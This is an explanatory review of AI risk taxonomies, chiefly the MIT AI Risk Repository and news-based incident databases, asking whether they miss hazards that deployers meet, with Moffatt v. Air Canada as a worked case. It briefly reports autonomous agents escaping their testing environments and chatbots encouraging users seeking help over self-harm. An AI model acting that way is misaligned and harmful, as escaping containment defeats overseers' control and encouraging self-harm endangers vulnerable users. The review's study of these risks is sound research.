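# Do researchers' AI risk taxonomies miss the hazards that deployers meet?

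## What it means for a list of AI risks to miss a hazard

A taxonomy of AI risk is a list of the ways AI systems can do damage, sorted into categories. Researchers, companies and public bodies have written dozens of them. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 74, all but five published after 2020, and merged them into one list of 24 subdomains. Several later studies use this list, the MIT AI Risk Repository, as their standard of comparison. Most taxonomies are based on academic literature and expert opinion. A bank that runs a chatbot, or a hospital that buys a triage tool, may have problems that neither source records. Researchers can try to measure whether the lists leave out such problems, and how many.

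If a list of AI risks lacks a hazard, a company that works from the list will probably not test for that hazard or set money aside for it. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, say that organisations usually use such lists in red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose before launch to find its faults), impact assessments, and audits of risks and past incidents. Slattery and colleagues recommend their 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews and as a guide to where a company should focus its effort. Insurance is a newer use. Lloyd's of London launched cover for AI malfunctions in 2025, according to a news report attached to *Incident 639* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. A company buying such cover has to know which losses to ask about.

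### Hazards, harms and the people who meet them

A hazard is a source or situation that could cause harm, and a harm is loss or damage that has happened to someone or something. Risk combines the chance that a hazard causes harm with how bad that harm would be. Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) use the three words in much this way in *Not My Voice!*, a study of speech generators. If a shop's chatbot can misstate the refund rules, the chatbot is a hazard, and any money a customer loses by believing it is a harm.

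Published lists don't separate hazards from harms as cleanly. The MIT list includes both "lack of capability or robustness", which is a hazard, and "environmental harm". Two lists can therefore seem to disagree when one names a hazard and the other names the harm it causes.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that has been drafting common terms for AI reporting, defines the term more narrowly. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "AI incident" for events with actual harm and classes near misses as "AI hazards".

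There are also five roles to distinguish. A researcher studies AI risks, usually without running the systems in question, and a developer builds or trains those systems. A deployer puts a system to work. The EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines a deployer as any person or organisation, public or private, "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. An airline with a chatbot on its website is therefore a deployer, but someone asking a chatbot for recipes at home is not. A user operates the system or talks to it, and is often the deployer's employee or customer. Yesiltuna (2026) records that one negotiating text of the Act said "user" where the final law says "deployer", so "user" may mean deployer in older documents. An affected outsider never uses the system but can be harmed by it. Hutiri and colleagues describe callers in the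 United States who used synthetic voices to send police to the homes of innocent people, who had no dealings with the speech generator but stood to suffer the most.

### Top-down and bottom-up lists

Researchers who build a taxonomy from the top down choose the categories before they look at cases, drawing on literature, theory, regulation or expert opinion. Weidinger and colleagues based their influential taxonomy of language-model risks on expert discussions, workshops and a literature review, and Shelby and colleagues based theirs on a review of published research. The advantage of this method is that researchers can name a hazard before anyone has been hurt. Its weakness, as La Malfa and colleagues point out, is that the list takes its scope from earlier research. The method has no obvious way to include hazards that researchers have not written about.

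A bottom-up taxonomy derives its categories from reported events or from what users, workers or operators describe. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract short concepts from summaries of Reddit posts about AI harms, merge the duplicates and arrange the concepts into a hierarchy, without giving it an existing taxonomy. Such a list stays close to experience, but it can include only what somebody noticed and reported. It can therefore miss gradual harms that produce no event to record, such as workers slowly losing a skill because a machine exercises it for them.

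The distinction is one of degree. Even Rowe and colleagues summarised their posts using a codebook based partly on categories from incident databases. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) openly mixed the methods in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. They started from earlier taxonomies and more than 1,500 documented incidents and issues, asked experts for comments, and revised the categories wherever volunteers labelled the same case differently.

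### Absent, coarse or underweighted

A hazard is absent from a list when no category fits it. To measure absence, researchers give people a set of cases and the list, and let them answer that nothing fits. The absence rate is the fraction of cases that fit no category. La Malfa and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 26 workers. Each worker sorted five scenarios about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) into three taxonomies, and could answer "no good fit". The reported success rates were between 96% and 98% for all three taxonomies. Taken alone, that result would suggest that the lists miss almost no hazards.

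The absence rate should not be interpreted on its own, because people will find a category for a hazard if one is broad enough. A category called "other" would bring any list's absence rate down to zero. When the workers used the MIT list, 52% of their classifications went into a single category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". A category that fits a hazard but is too broad to guide action is coarse, and the usual measure of coarseness is the share of all cases that fall into one catch-all category.

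That measure can also mislead, since a category may be large simply because the trouble is common. In La Malfa and colleagues' own taxonomy, the category "Erroneous Actions" holds 30.6% of their generated scenarios. A category is too broad when its cases call for different remedies. Hutiri and colleagues make this complaint about "malicious use" in the taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues. Someone may clone a voice to troll a stranger or to sway an election, and a category covering both is, in their words, "too broad to offer actionable insights".

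Finally, a list can underweight a hazard, meaning that it has a category that fits well enough, but the category gets less attention than the harm warrants. We can measure this gap as the category's share of recorded incidents (*q*) minus its share of the list's entries (*p*). If fraud made up 5% of a list and 20% of incidents, the gap *q* − *p* would be 15 percentage points. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' documents, the MIT list and news-based incidents in this way, and calculated a confidence interval for each difference to avoid mistaking chance variation for a real gap.

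An incident that fits no category on a list is stronger evidence of a missed hazard than a gap between the hazard's share of the list's entries and its share of recorded incidents. The number of entries depends on how finely a list's authors split a topic and how often they repeat themselves, and one good entry on fraud may be all a company needs. Incident counts give a small overcharge the same weight as a death, and news-based records have their own biases. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their repository does not capture likelihood or severity. Anyone who compares shares is therefore treating how often a hazard is mentioned as a measure of its importance.

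Coverage also has to be checked in both directions, because checking whether list A contains everything on list B can expose gaps in A but not in B. Rowe and colleagues checked both ways and found that three of the 24 MIT subdomains, including the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems, had no counterpart in their Reddit taxonomy. They also found harms that the MIT list did not describe, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. La Malfa and colleagues checked in only one direction. They looked for each of the 15 categories of their new taxonomy in ten older classifications, which cannot show what the new taxonomy lacks.

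### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, illustrates these distinctions. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline accepted no such claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduction on 17 November, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The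 two sides still could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

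The MIT list includes the hazard. Subdomain 3.1, "False or misleading information", covers incorrect information that AI systems produce inadvertently, and its description mentions material harm to people who act on false beliefs. The AI Incident Database's software put the case there, but other subdomains could also fit. In a Spanish-language test copy of the same record, *Incidente 639*, the software assigned 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness". A human coder might consider 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", but that label would shift the fault onto the customer, and the tribunal found Moffatt's reliance reasonable. Subdomain 7.4 mentions accountability problems that result from AI decisions being hard to explain, but the outcome of this dispute did not depend on explaining the chatbot's decisions. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it was running, and Rivers decided the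 case without knowing.

The best-fitting category for the airline is broad. A manager who reads "False or misleading information" has a reason to test the chatbot's accuracy, which would have been a good start. But the label would apply equally to a chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong, and it doesn't identify three separate problems, probably for separate departments. The company may be bound by what the chatbot tells customers, so the lawyers need a view on liability before the first complaint arrives. The chatbot's answers and the written policy can come to differ, so the web team has to compare them whenever either changes. Someone must be able to settle a claim once staff know that the chatbot was wrong, so customer relations needs authority to pay.

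Some lists come closer to covering the hazards that deployers meet. According to Hutiri and colleagues, the AIAAIC database, the collection of incidents behind Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy, has headings for an organisation's own legal, financial, operational and reputational losses. But those headings name consequences, so an airline would still need to find the cause elsewhere.

One case can't show whether lists give this kind of trouble too little weight, because measuring that requires shares across many cases. But two public records of this case show how a deployer's losses can go uncounted, since neither lists the deployer among the harmed parties. The AI Incident Database names Air Canada as both developer and deployer of the chatbot, and lists only Moffatt as harmed. The entry in the OECD's news monitor, *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect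 Fare Advice* (2024), lists "Consumers" as the only affected stakeholders, although it tags the harm as economic and reputational. Yet Perset and Aranda's definitions include financial and reputational harm to organisations, under harm to property.

Whether to count the airline as harmed may depend on who is using the list. A regulator could fairly decide not to, because the airline caused the loss and the tribunal's order mostly moved that loss to where it belonged. But a list used by a company's risk manager ought to help the company avoid losing a case like this one, which the BBC and *The Washington Post* covered.

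### Whose experience a study records

Deployers rarely supply the data in this field. Abercrombie and colleagues attribute this to a lack of legislation and reporting standards, without which developers and deployers have little incentive to admit problems that could increase their legal, financial or reputational exposure. Most studies therefore use substitute sources of data, each of which covers a different part of what goes wrong.

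Developers who document a model know its technical limits, but often cannot know who will use it or for what. Users know what a chatbot did to them, but rarely what the episode cost the company. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that users on Reddit are also younger, better educated, more often male and more often American than the public. Workers know their own tasks well, but in La Malfa and colleagues' study, most of the scenarios behind the taxonomy came from a language model, and workers rated only a sample of them. News reports cover what journalists consider worth reporting, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that publicly reported events are probably only a subset of all events.

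If "real-world harms" differ from researchers' lists, the difference may thus reflect news coverage. Findings about "users" may also reveal little about the firms that serve them. Moffatt's case is public because Moffatt took an $880 claim to a tribunal. If Air Canada had paid Moffatt in February 2023, the chatbot's error would probably be recorded only in the airline's complaints file.

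## The MIT AI Risk Repository: one list built from 74 frameworks

Slattery and colleagues set out to collect AI risks that others had already listed, not to discover new ones. They arranged the risks in a common order because existing lists often used one word for different problems. "Privacy", for example, could refer to a model leaking its training data or to a government watching its citizens. A hazard could enter the MIT AI Risk Repository only if it appeared in a published framework that the team found and accepted.

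### Finding the frameworks

On 4 April 2024 the team searched seven preprint servers and Scopus, a database of academic literature. They looked for English-language documents that contained a term for AI, a term such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and the word "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The search, the references they followed up and the first suggestions from experts produced 17,288 records.

Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using ASReview, a program that learns from the reviewers' choices and moves the most promising records to the top of the list. They planned to stop when, among other conditions, the last 50 records had all been irrelevant, and they never looked at 9,343 records. This approach nearly missed one of four papers that the team already considered essential, which was still several thousand places down the list when the reviewers were ready to stop. They switched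 to a different model, which ranked the missing paper among its first two suggestions. After reading 91 documents in full, the team kept 43.

The list has since grown through recommendations. By December 2025, experts, authors whose frameworks were already listed, and visitors to the project's website had proposed 122 more documents, and the team had accepted 31. Experts had also suggested nine of the original 43, so 40 of the 74 frameworks came from recommendations. This is a sensible way to find obscure papers, but it favours work that AI risk researchers already know, so nobody is likely to suggest a bank's internal checklist.

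The exclusion rules matter even more to deployers. Slattery and colleagues wanted lists that apply across sectors and countries, so they left out taxonomies confined to one sector, place, kind of risk or specific tool, along with documents about how organisations assess risk. These rules kept the project manageable, but a hospital's or an insurer's particular hazards are most likely to appear in the documents they exclude. Slattery and colleagues suggest that people in a narrow field, such as medical diagnostics, may do better with a specialised taxonomy.

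### Extracting the risks

Five of the repository's authors copied the risk categories and subcategories from each framework into a database, keeping the original wording. One person extracted each risk, and one person later classified it. The table shows how the database has grown.

| Version | Frameworks | Risk entries | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
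| March 2026 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

Some of the 1,725 entries overlap or repeat each other. Some are as broad as "privacy risks" while others describe one way privacy can fail, and a risk enters the database again each time another framework lists it. For instance, the database includes both the 2021 and 2022 versions of the taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, and Slattery and colleagues record the same 13 subdomains for each.

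### Best-fit framework synthesis

The team sorted the entries using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. Researchers choose an existing framework and try to classify all their material with it. They then look for themes in whatever does not fit, revise the framework to include them, and repeat until the material has a place. This is faster than building categories from nothing, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the first framework acts as a "lens" on everything that follows.

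The repository started from Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks, which was highly cited, unusually broad and already revised over several papers. That taxonomy had 20 subcategories in six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms.

Slattery and colleagues revised the taxonomy in rounds. One author first tried it on 100 entries. Most of those that did not fit concerned technical failures, attacks on AI systems, or competition and weak governance, so the team added a seventh domain for system safety and several new subdomains. After a second batch of 100, they reworded labels that made sense only for language models. The same author then classified the remaining 577 entries, and the team split one subdomain in two to separate AI systems that pursue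 their own goals from those that merely have dangerous capabilities, which brought the total to 23. A 24th subdomain, multi-agent risks, had been added by April 2025 and covers problems that arise when AI systems interact.

The starting taxonomy determined much of the final list. Six of the seven final domains are Weidinger and colleagues' six areas under new or wider names. For example, "information hazards" became "Privacy and security". These areas mostly describe harm to individuals and society, because Weidinger and colleagues were studying those harms. None covers what an organisation loses when its own AI system goes wrong. The team would have had a reason to add such a domain only if another framework had included an entry, such as one about a company's legal liability, that didn't fit anywhere in the taxonomy.

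The method can also produce a list with few missing hazards but many coarse categories, because an entry that fits nowhere forces a change, while an entry that fits loosely into a broad category does not. For example, Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy had one subcategory for spreading false information and another for "causing material harm" by doing so, in fields such as medicine or law. The second is close to what happened to Jake Moffatt, who lost money by believing Air Canada's chatbot. The repository team started from that taxonomy but merged the two subcategories in the first round of changes. Material harm now appears only in the description of subdomain 3.1, "False or misleading information", so the original taxonomy would have been slightly more useful to an airline.

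Subdomain 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", is broader still. It covers systems that lack a skill, meet conditions unlike their training data, are thrown off by noisy or hostile inputs, or have bugs or design oversights. A deployer might replace a product that lacks a skill but ask the supplier to repair one with a bug. The category is too broad if all the cases in a category should call for the same remedy.

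The good fit between entries and subdomains is weak evidence that the taxonomy is complete, because Slattery and colleagues revised the taxonomy until the relevant entries fitted, which almost guaranteed the result. In the March 2026 version, they placed 1,506 of the 1,725 entries, or 87%, in the domain taxonomy, and they say that the rest lacked detail or did not meet their definition of risk. They have not formally tested whether outsiders can use the taxonomy to classify new risks consistently, and the workers in La Malfa and colleagues' study had trouble doing so.

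The growth of the database is somewhat better evidence. The number of entries more than doubled between August 2024 and March 2026, but the team needed only one new subdomain. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), one of the nine newest frameworks classifies 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, and another, from the research organisation MITRE, draws on 135 incidents involving chatbots. Neither led to a 25th subdomain. This suggests that few publicly reported incidents fall completely outside the list, although it could also mean that the subdomains are broad enough to cover almost anything.

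### The causal taxonomy

The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. A second, causal taxonomy sorts the same entries by how they come about. The team adapted it from a 2016 paper by Roman Yampolskiy on the ways AI could become dangerous, again changing the categories over three rounds. Each entry gets one label for each of three features:

- *Entity:* whether a human or an AI system causes the risk.
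- *Intent:* whether the outcome is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- *Timing:* whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each feature also has an "other" label for entries that are ambiguous or that span both options.

In the March 2026 version, the frameworks attribute 42% of the classified risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%. Most risks (62%) arise after deployment, 13% arise before it, and 25% arise at both stages or have no stated time.

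The timing figure suggests that researchers mostly think about AI in use, but not necessarily about the problems deployers face, because "after deployment" includes everything that happens once a system has been released, whoever is responsible. In the April 2025 data, Slattery and colleagues gave that label to 93% of the entries on fraud and scams and 90% of those on disinformation and surveillance. Many of these entries describe criminals or governments using AI against other people, so a company can learn little from them about what could go wrong with a system it has just bought.

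The entity labels are similarly limited, because "human" does not distinguish a developer from a deployer or a user. The team also classified each entry by its wording, so an entry worded "the model generates" counts as a risk caused by AI even if its author blamed the people who built the model. The team labelled 66% of the entries under "False or misleading information" as unintentionally caused by AI, and Moffatt's case would probably get the same label. But the tribunal faulted the airline for failing to take reasonable care, and a company can act on that finding more easily than on the idea that its chatbot made a mistake.

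These percentages also shift as the collection grows. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reports that the team attributed 51% of the risks in the first version to AI and 34% to humans. The change since then may reflect which frameworks the team added more than any change in AI.

### What the source frameworks cover

In the March 2026 version, the average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. The narrowest covers one, and the broadest covers 20, missing about 17% of them. When the repository launched in 2024, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, announced that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks.

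A framework can score low because its topic is narrow. One of the 74 surveys research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, so carbon emissions are outside its scope. Still, a company that used a single published framework as its checklist would, on average, find two-thirds of the subdomains missing. That is a good reason to use a merged list, but it doesn't show that the merged list is complete. The 24 subdomains were derived from the frameworks, so a hazard that all of them overlooked would not affect the scores.

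The April 2025 version gives the fullest breakdown by subdomain. The table shows eight of the 24 subdomains, with the share of all entries that fall under each and the share of frameworks that mention it.

| Subdomain | Share of entries | Share of frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 57% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | 56% |
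| False or misleading information | 3% | 37% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 5% |
| AI welfare and rights | <1% | 3% |

More frameworks mention discrimination than any other subdomain, followed by privacy, at 59%. AI welfare and multi-agent risks come last, and in March 2026 still appeared in only 3% and 7% of frameworks. Few frameworks mention competitive dynamics, meaning races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. Yet MIT Sloan's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, which draws on a later expert survey that used the same subdomains, lists competitive pressure among the threats businesses should watch.

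The two columns can rank the same pair of subdomains differently. Toxic content has more than twice as many entries as false information, but slightly fewer frameworks mention it. Researchers probably divide toxic content more finely, into categories such as hate speech, violence and pornography. Multi-agent risks have more than half as many entries as cyberattacks and weapons, a subdomain that appears in eleven times as many frameworks. One of the few frameworks that mention multi-agent risks covers nothing else. Anyone who uses the repository to measure researchers' attention therefore has to say whether they mean the share of entries or the share of frameworks, and neither measures how often a harm occurs.

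### Biases of a list built from literature

The repository reflects the interests of the people who write frameworks. Of the 65 frameworks in the April 2025 version, 35 had a corresponding author at a university and 15 had one in industry. The most common single affiliation was Google DeepMind, an AI developer. Some frameworks came from neither universities nor developers, such as a 2018 report by the insurer Allianz, but few seem to come from organisations writing about AI that they bought and used.

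Many of the frameworks also draw on one another's sources. Twenty were narrative reviews and seven were systematic reviews, while 25 did not explain their method in any detail. Later reviews will probably repeat the risks that early papers named, which raises the count for those risks but not for the ones early papers left out. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their list probably omits some risks that its sources missed.

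Domino and Weedon (2026) argue more broadly in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that no AI risk taxonomy is neutral, because people decide which risks to include and measure, and that technical framing crowds out questions of rights, accountability and remedy. The repository only partly fits this description. In April 2025, 76% of its frameworks discussed socioeconomic or environmental harm, slightly more than discussed technical safety. But the criticism about remedy does apply, because no subdomain covers what happens after an AI system has wronged somebody, such as whether the person can complain and whether anyone has the authority to put things right. The closest subdomain, "Governance failure", is about regulation and oversight.

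The repository is also slow to cover new uses of AI, because researchers must first write a framework about them and the team must then find and classify it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the repository, planned an update for every quarter of 2025 (*Repository Updates*, 2024) but released two, in April and December. Slattery and colleagues note that most of the frameworks focus on language models and give less attention to AI agents, which many companies now use.

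### Risks that no incident would reveal

A list of this kind can nevertheless include harms that nobody has observed yet, which a record of past events cannot. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues labelled only ten of their 20 subcategories "observed" and the other ten "anticipated". The anticipated ones included fraud, help with writing code for cyberattacks, and overreliance on systems that seem human.

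Agents are a more recent example. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that incidents of autonomous agents escaping their testing environments have intensified discussion of AI risk. The repository already included this hazard in August 2024, under its subdomains for AI systems that act against their designers' goals and for dangerous capabilities, though the frameworks may have contained too little detail about agents to help a company secure one.

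Slow harms are also easier to find in literature than in incident records. The same MIT group uses the repository's taxonomies to classify reported incidents, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that its severity ratings do not capture harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement. The repository has a subdomain for inequality and declining job quality, which 41% of its frameworks mentioned as of April 2025. AI welfare is a more extreme case. A list built from reported incidents would be unlikely to include it, because nobody can yet establish that an AI system has been harmed.

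The MIT AI Risk Initiative's guidance is for AI assistants to use the repository for questions about which risks exist and the initiative's incident tracker for questions about observed harms, and to keep predictions separate from reports. Deployers could sensibly use the two resources the same way, but they would still lack information. The repository can list a harm without evidence that it has ever occurred. A risk manager with a limited budget needs some record of what has gone wrong elsewhere to decide which of the 24 subdomains to fund this year.

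## Incident databases: what reaches the news and what does not

A risk manager who wants to know what has gone wrong elsewhere will probably turn to the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor or the AIAAIC repository, which all rely mainly on news stories. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the three, merged the duplicates and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. These incidents are a poor sample of AI failures, because any of several people can keep an event from becoming an entry.

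### How an event becomes an entry

An incident reaches the AI Incident Database only if somebody notices a harm and connects it with AI. People who are refused a bank loan seldom learn whether a model made the decision. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone identifying the pattern. Companies also overlook failures in their own systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

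Slow harms are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone could report. None of its records contains a child's own account, because they all came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms.

A journalist then has to think the event worth covering. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites a finding that a disaster in Africa needs 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get equal coverage in American media. The figure may not carry over to AI, but Mengesha and colleagues expect a similar bias towards sudden, dramatic events with English-speaking victims who can make themselves heard. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI increases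 the number of reports over time, but individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine, and the second effect is probably much larger.

A contributor then submits the article. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them. Most contributors told the editors that they submit articles they happen to read, although some set up keyword alerts or search in other languages with translation software. The database's coverage therefore depends heavily on the reading habits of about a hundred people, who may never see a story in an insurance trade journal.

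Finally, an editor decides whether to accept the report and how to count it. Editors accept allegations and near misses if an AI system played some part. Counting is harder, as Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended, and the editors could have recorded one incident or one for each family. A chatbot with a low error rate can likewise mislead thousands of customers in the same way. One entry may therefore represent one person or thousands, so the number of entries doesn't show how many people were affected.

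Small preferences at each step compound. Suppose a deepfake fraud has an 80% chance of getting past each of these four people and a billing error has a 40% chance. About 41% of the frauds would reach the database, but under 3% of the billing errors would, so a twofold advantage at each step becomes sixteenfold overall. These percentages are invented because nobody knows the true ones, but Mengesha and colleagues also expect the biases to multiply.

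Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, American users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and compared the result with the AI Incident Database. The database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures, they estimated about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimate assumes that other chatbots respond much as ChatGPT does, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the database would contain fewer than one in a thousand cases. Most of those conversations presumably did not end in injury, and the ones that did are more likely to have made the news.

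The same estimates show why a rising count can mislead. The number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to a third, even though entries in the database rose sixfold.

### The OECD monitor and AIAAIC

The OECD monitor uses software in place of contributors and editors. It takes clusters of related articles from a news service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. In spring 2026 it listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Duplication accounts for part of the difference. The software groups articles over a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit filed months after a death can become a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries in the monitor that matched their self-harm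 question for 2025, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend.

AIAAIC, which volunteers help to run, also draws on court records and research reports. The taxonomy that Abercrombie and colleagues built for it sorts 69 specific harms into nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. Annotators can assign several harms to an incident, and they mark each one as actual or potential. In early 2024 the group made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents over nine rounds. It used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among annotators, to find definitions that they understood differently.

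The most useful harm type for a deployer is "financial and business", which includes operational, legal and strategic damage to an organisation. Three of the eight other taxonomies in Abercrombie and colleagues' comparison, including the OECD's, have no such type. But Abercrombie and colleagues define harm as damage to "third-parties", and an airline that runs its own chatbot is not obviously a third party, so careful annotators could disagree about whether Air Canada's costs in the Moffatt case count. Nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy when it was published, so it is hard to know how often annotators would disagree.

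### What 1,600 incidents look like when sorted

The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies the MIT repository's categories to entries from the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model has classified 1,600 incidents by risk, cause and severity.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of these incidents were intentional and only 2% occurred before deployment. In the repository, the shares are 35% and 13%. The largest domain in the tracker is "malicious actors", followed by system failures. The vast majority of "malicious actors" incidents are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. According to the initiative's yearly figures, the share of incidents involving fraud rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share involving a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account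 for around half of all reports.

Some of this pattern must be real, because tools for copying faces and voices became cheap and good after 2022 and criminals had obvious uses for them. But deepfakes also make unusually good news stories, because AI is clearly involved and there is often a famous victim and a clip to show. The 2% figure is almost inevitable, since outsiders rarely see what goes wrong before a system is released.

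The falling share of capability failures is weak evidence that AI systems have become more reliable. If a database recorded 30 such failures among 100 incidents one year and 40 among 200 the next, their share would fall from 30% to 20% even though their number grew by a third. Journalists may also have lost interest in chatbots that make mistakes.

To separate the real rise in fraud from the rise in coverage, researchers would need data on how many people criminals target. Mengesha and colleagues tried to do this for deepfake scams but labeled the trend unclassifiable, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Rao and colleagues' comparison of researchers' lists with news incidents has the same problem.

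The mix also looks different for incidents involving large companies. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to US-listed companies that had provided or deployed the AI system. Of these, 796 (42%) were system failures, meaning false outputs, poor robustness or security weaknesses. The sample has its own bias, since Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of it. Still, a company deciding what to test in its own chatbot should probably give ordinary errors more attention than the tracker's totals suggest. Fraud also matters to that company, because its staff may receive a call from someone imitating the chief executive.

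Very few entries concern socioeconomic harm. Among the 1,901 matched incidents, for example, only 40 involved the concentration of power. Yet about three-quarters of the frameworks in the April 2025 version of the MIT repository discussed socioeconomic or environmental harm. The contrast probably reflects how hard it is to record slow harms as incidents more than how serious those harms are.

### Two reviewers and ten incidents

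All of the tracker's figures depend on a language model's labels. To check those labels, the MIT AI Risk Initiative first measured how well human reviewers agree with each other. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents and rated each one's severity for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31.

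The figure is a quadratic weighted kappa, which compares two people's actual disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts as the square of the difference between the two reviewers' ratings of a harm, so ratings of 1 and 2 count as a disagreement of 1, and ratings of 1 and 4 count as 9. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers' kappa of 0.31 means their disagreement was 69% of what chance would have produced. By a common convention, this is "fair" agreement, one band above "slight".

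The score comes from 100 ratings of only ten incidents. Someone who takes a grim view of one incident will probably rate several of its harms highly, so the check provides less information than 100 separate cases would. Each incident had just one risk category label, so changing one label would move the agreement rate by ten percentage points. If two reviewers agreed on seven of the ten incidents, a 95% confidence interval for their true rate of agreement would run from about 35% to 93%.

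The initiative concluded that the best language models can match human reviewers. That standard is easy to meet for severity, because the human reviewers hardly agreed with each other. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level on all five classifications after the team rewrote part of its instructions. But the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, which probably inflated the result. It plans a larger study with incidents held back for testing.

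The evidence for the category labels is better. Allmendinger and colleagues had a person and a language model label 100 incidents by risk type, victim, responsible company and other attributes, but not severity. The two sets of labels had an ordinary kappa of 0.92. Counts of incidents by category therefore seem usable, but a company should not yet rank its risks by the tracker's severity scores. This limits what the tracker can show about which harms a list underweights, because counts ignore severity.

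### Generative AI incidents, coded by hand

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, labelled 499 incidents by hand. These were all the generative AI cases they could find in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They left out the OECD monitor because software curates it and its definition is broader. Two researchers practised together on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately and settled every disagreement by discussion. For each incident they recorded up to two harms, up to two groups of people affected, and every failure that contributed.

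The table shows when the failures arose. The percentages add up to more than 100 because an incident can have several failures.

| Stage | Incidents | Share of 499 | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | 22% | Problematic data collection and use (86) |
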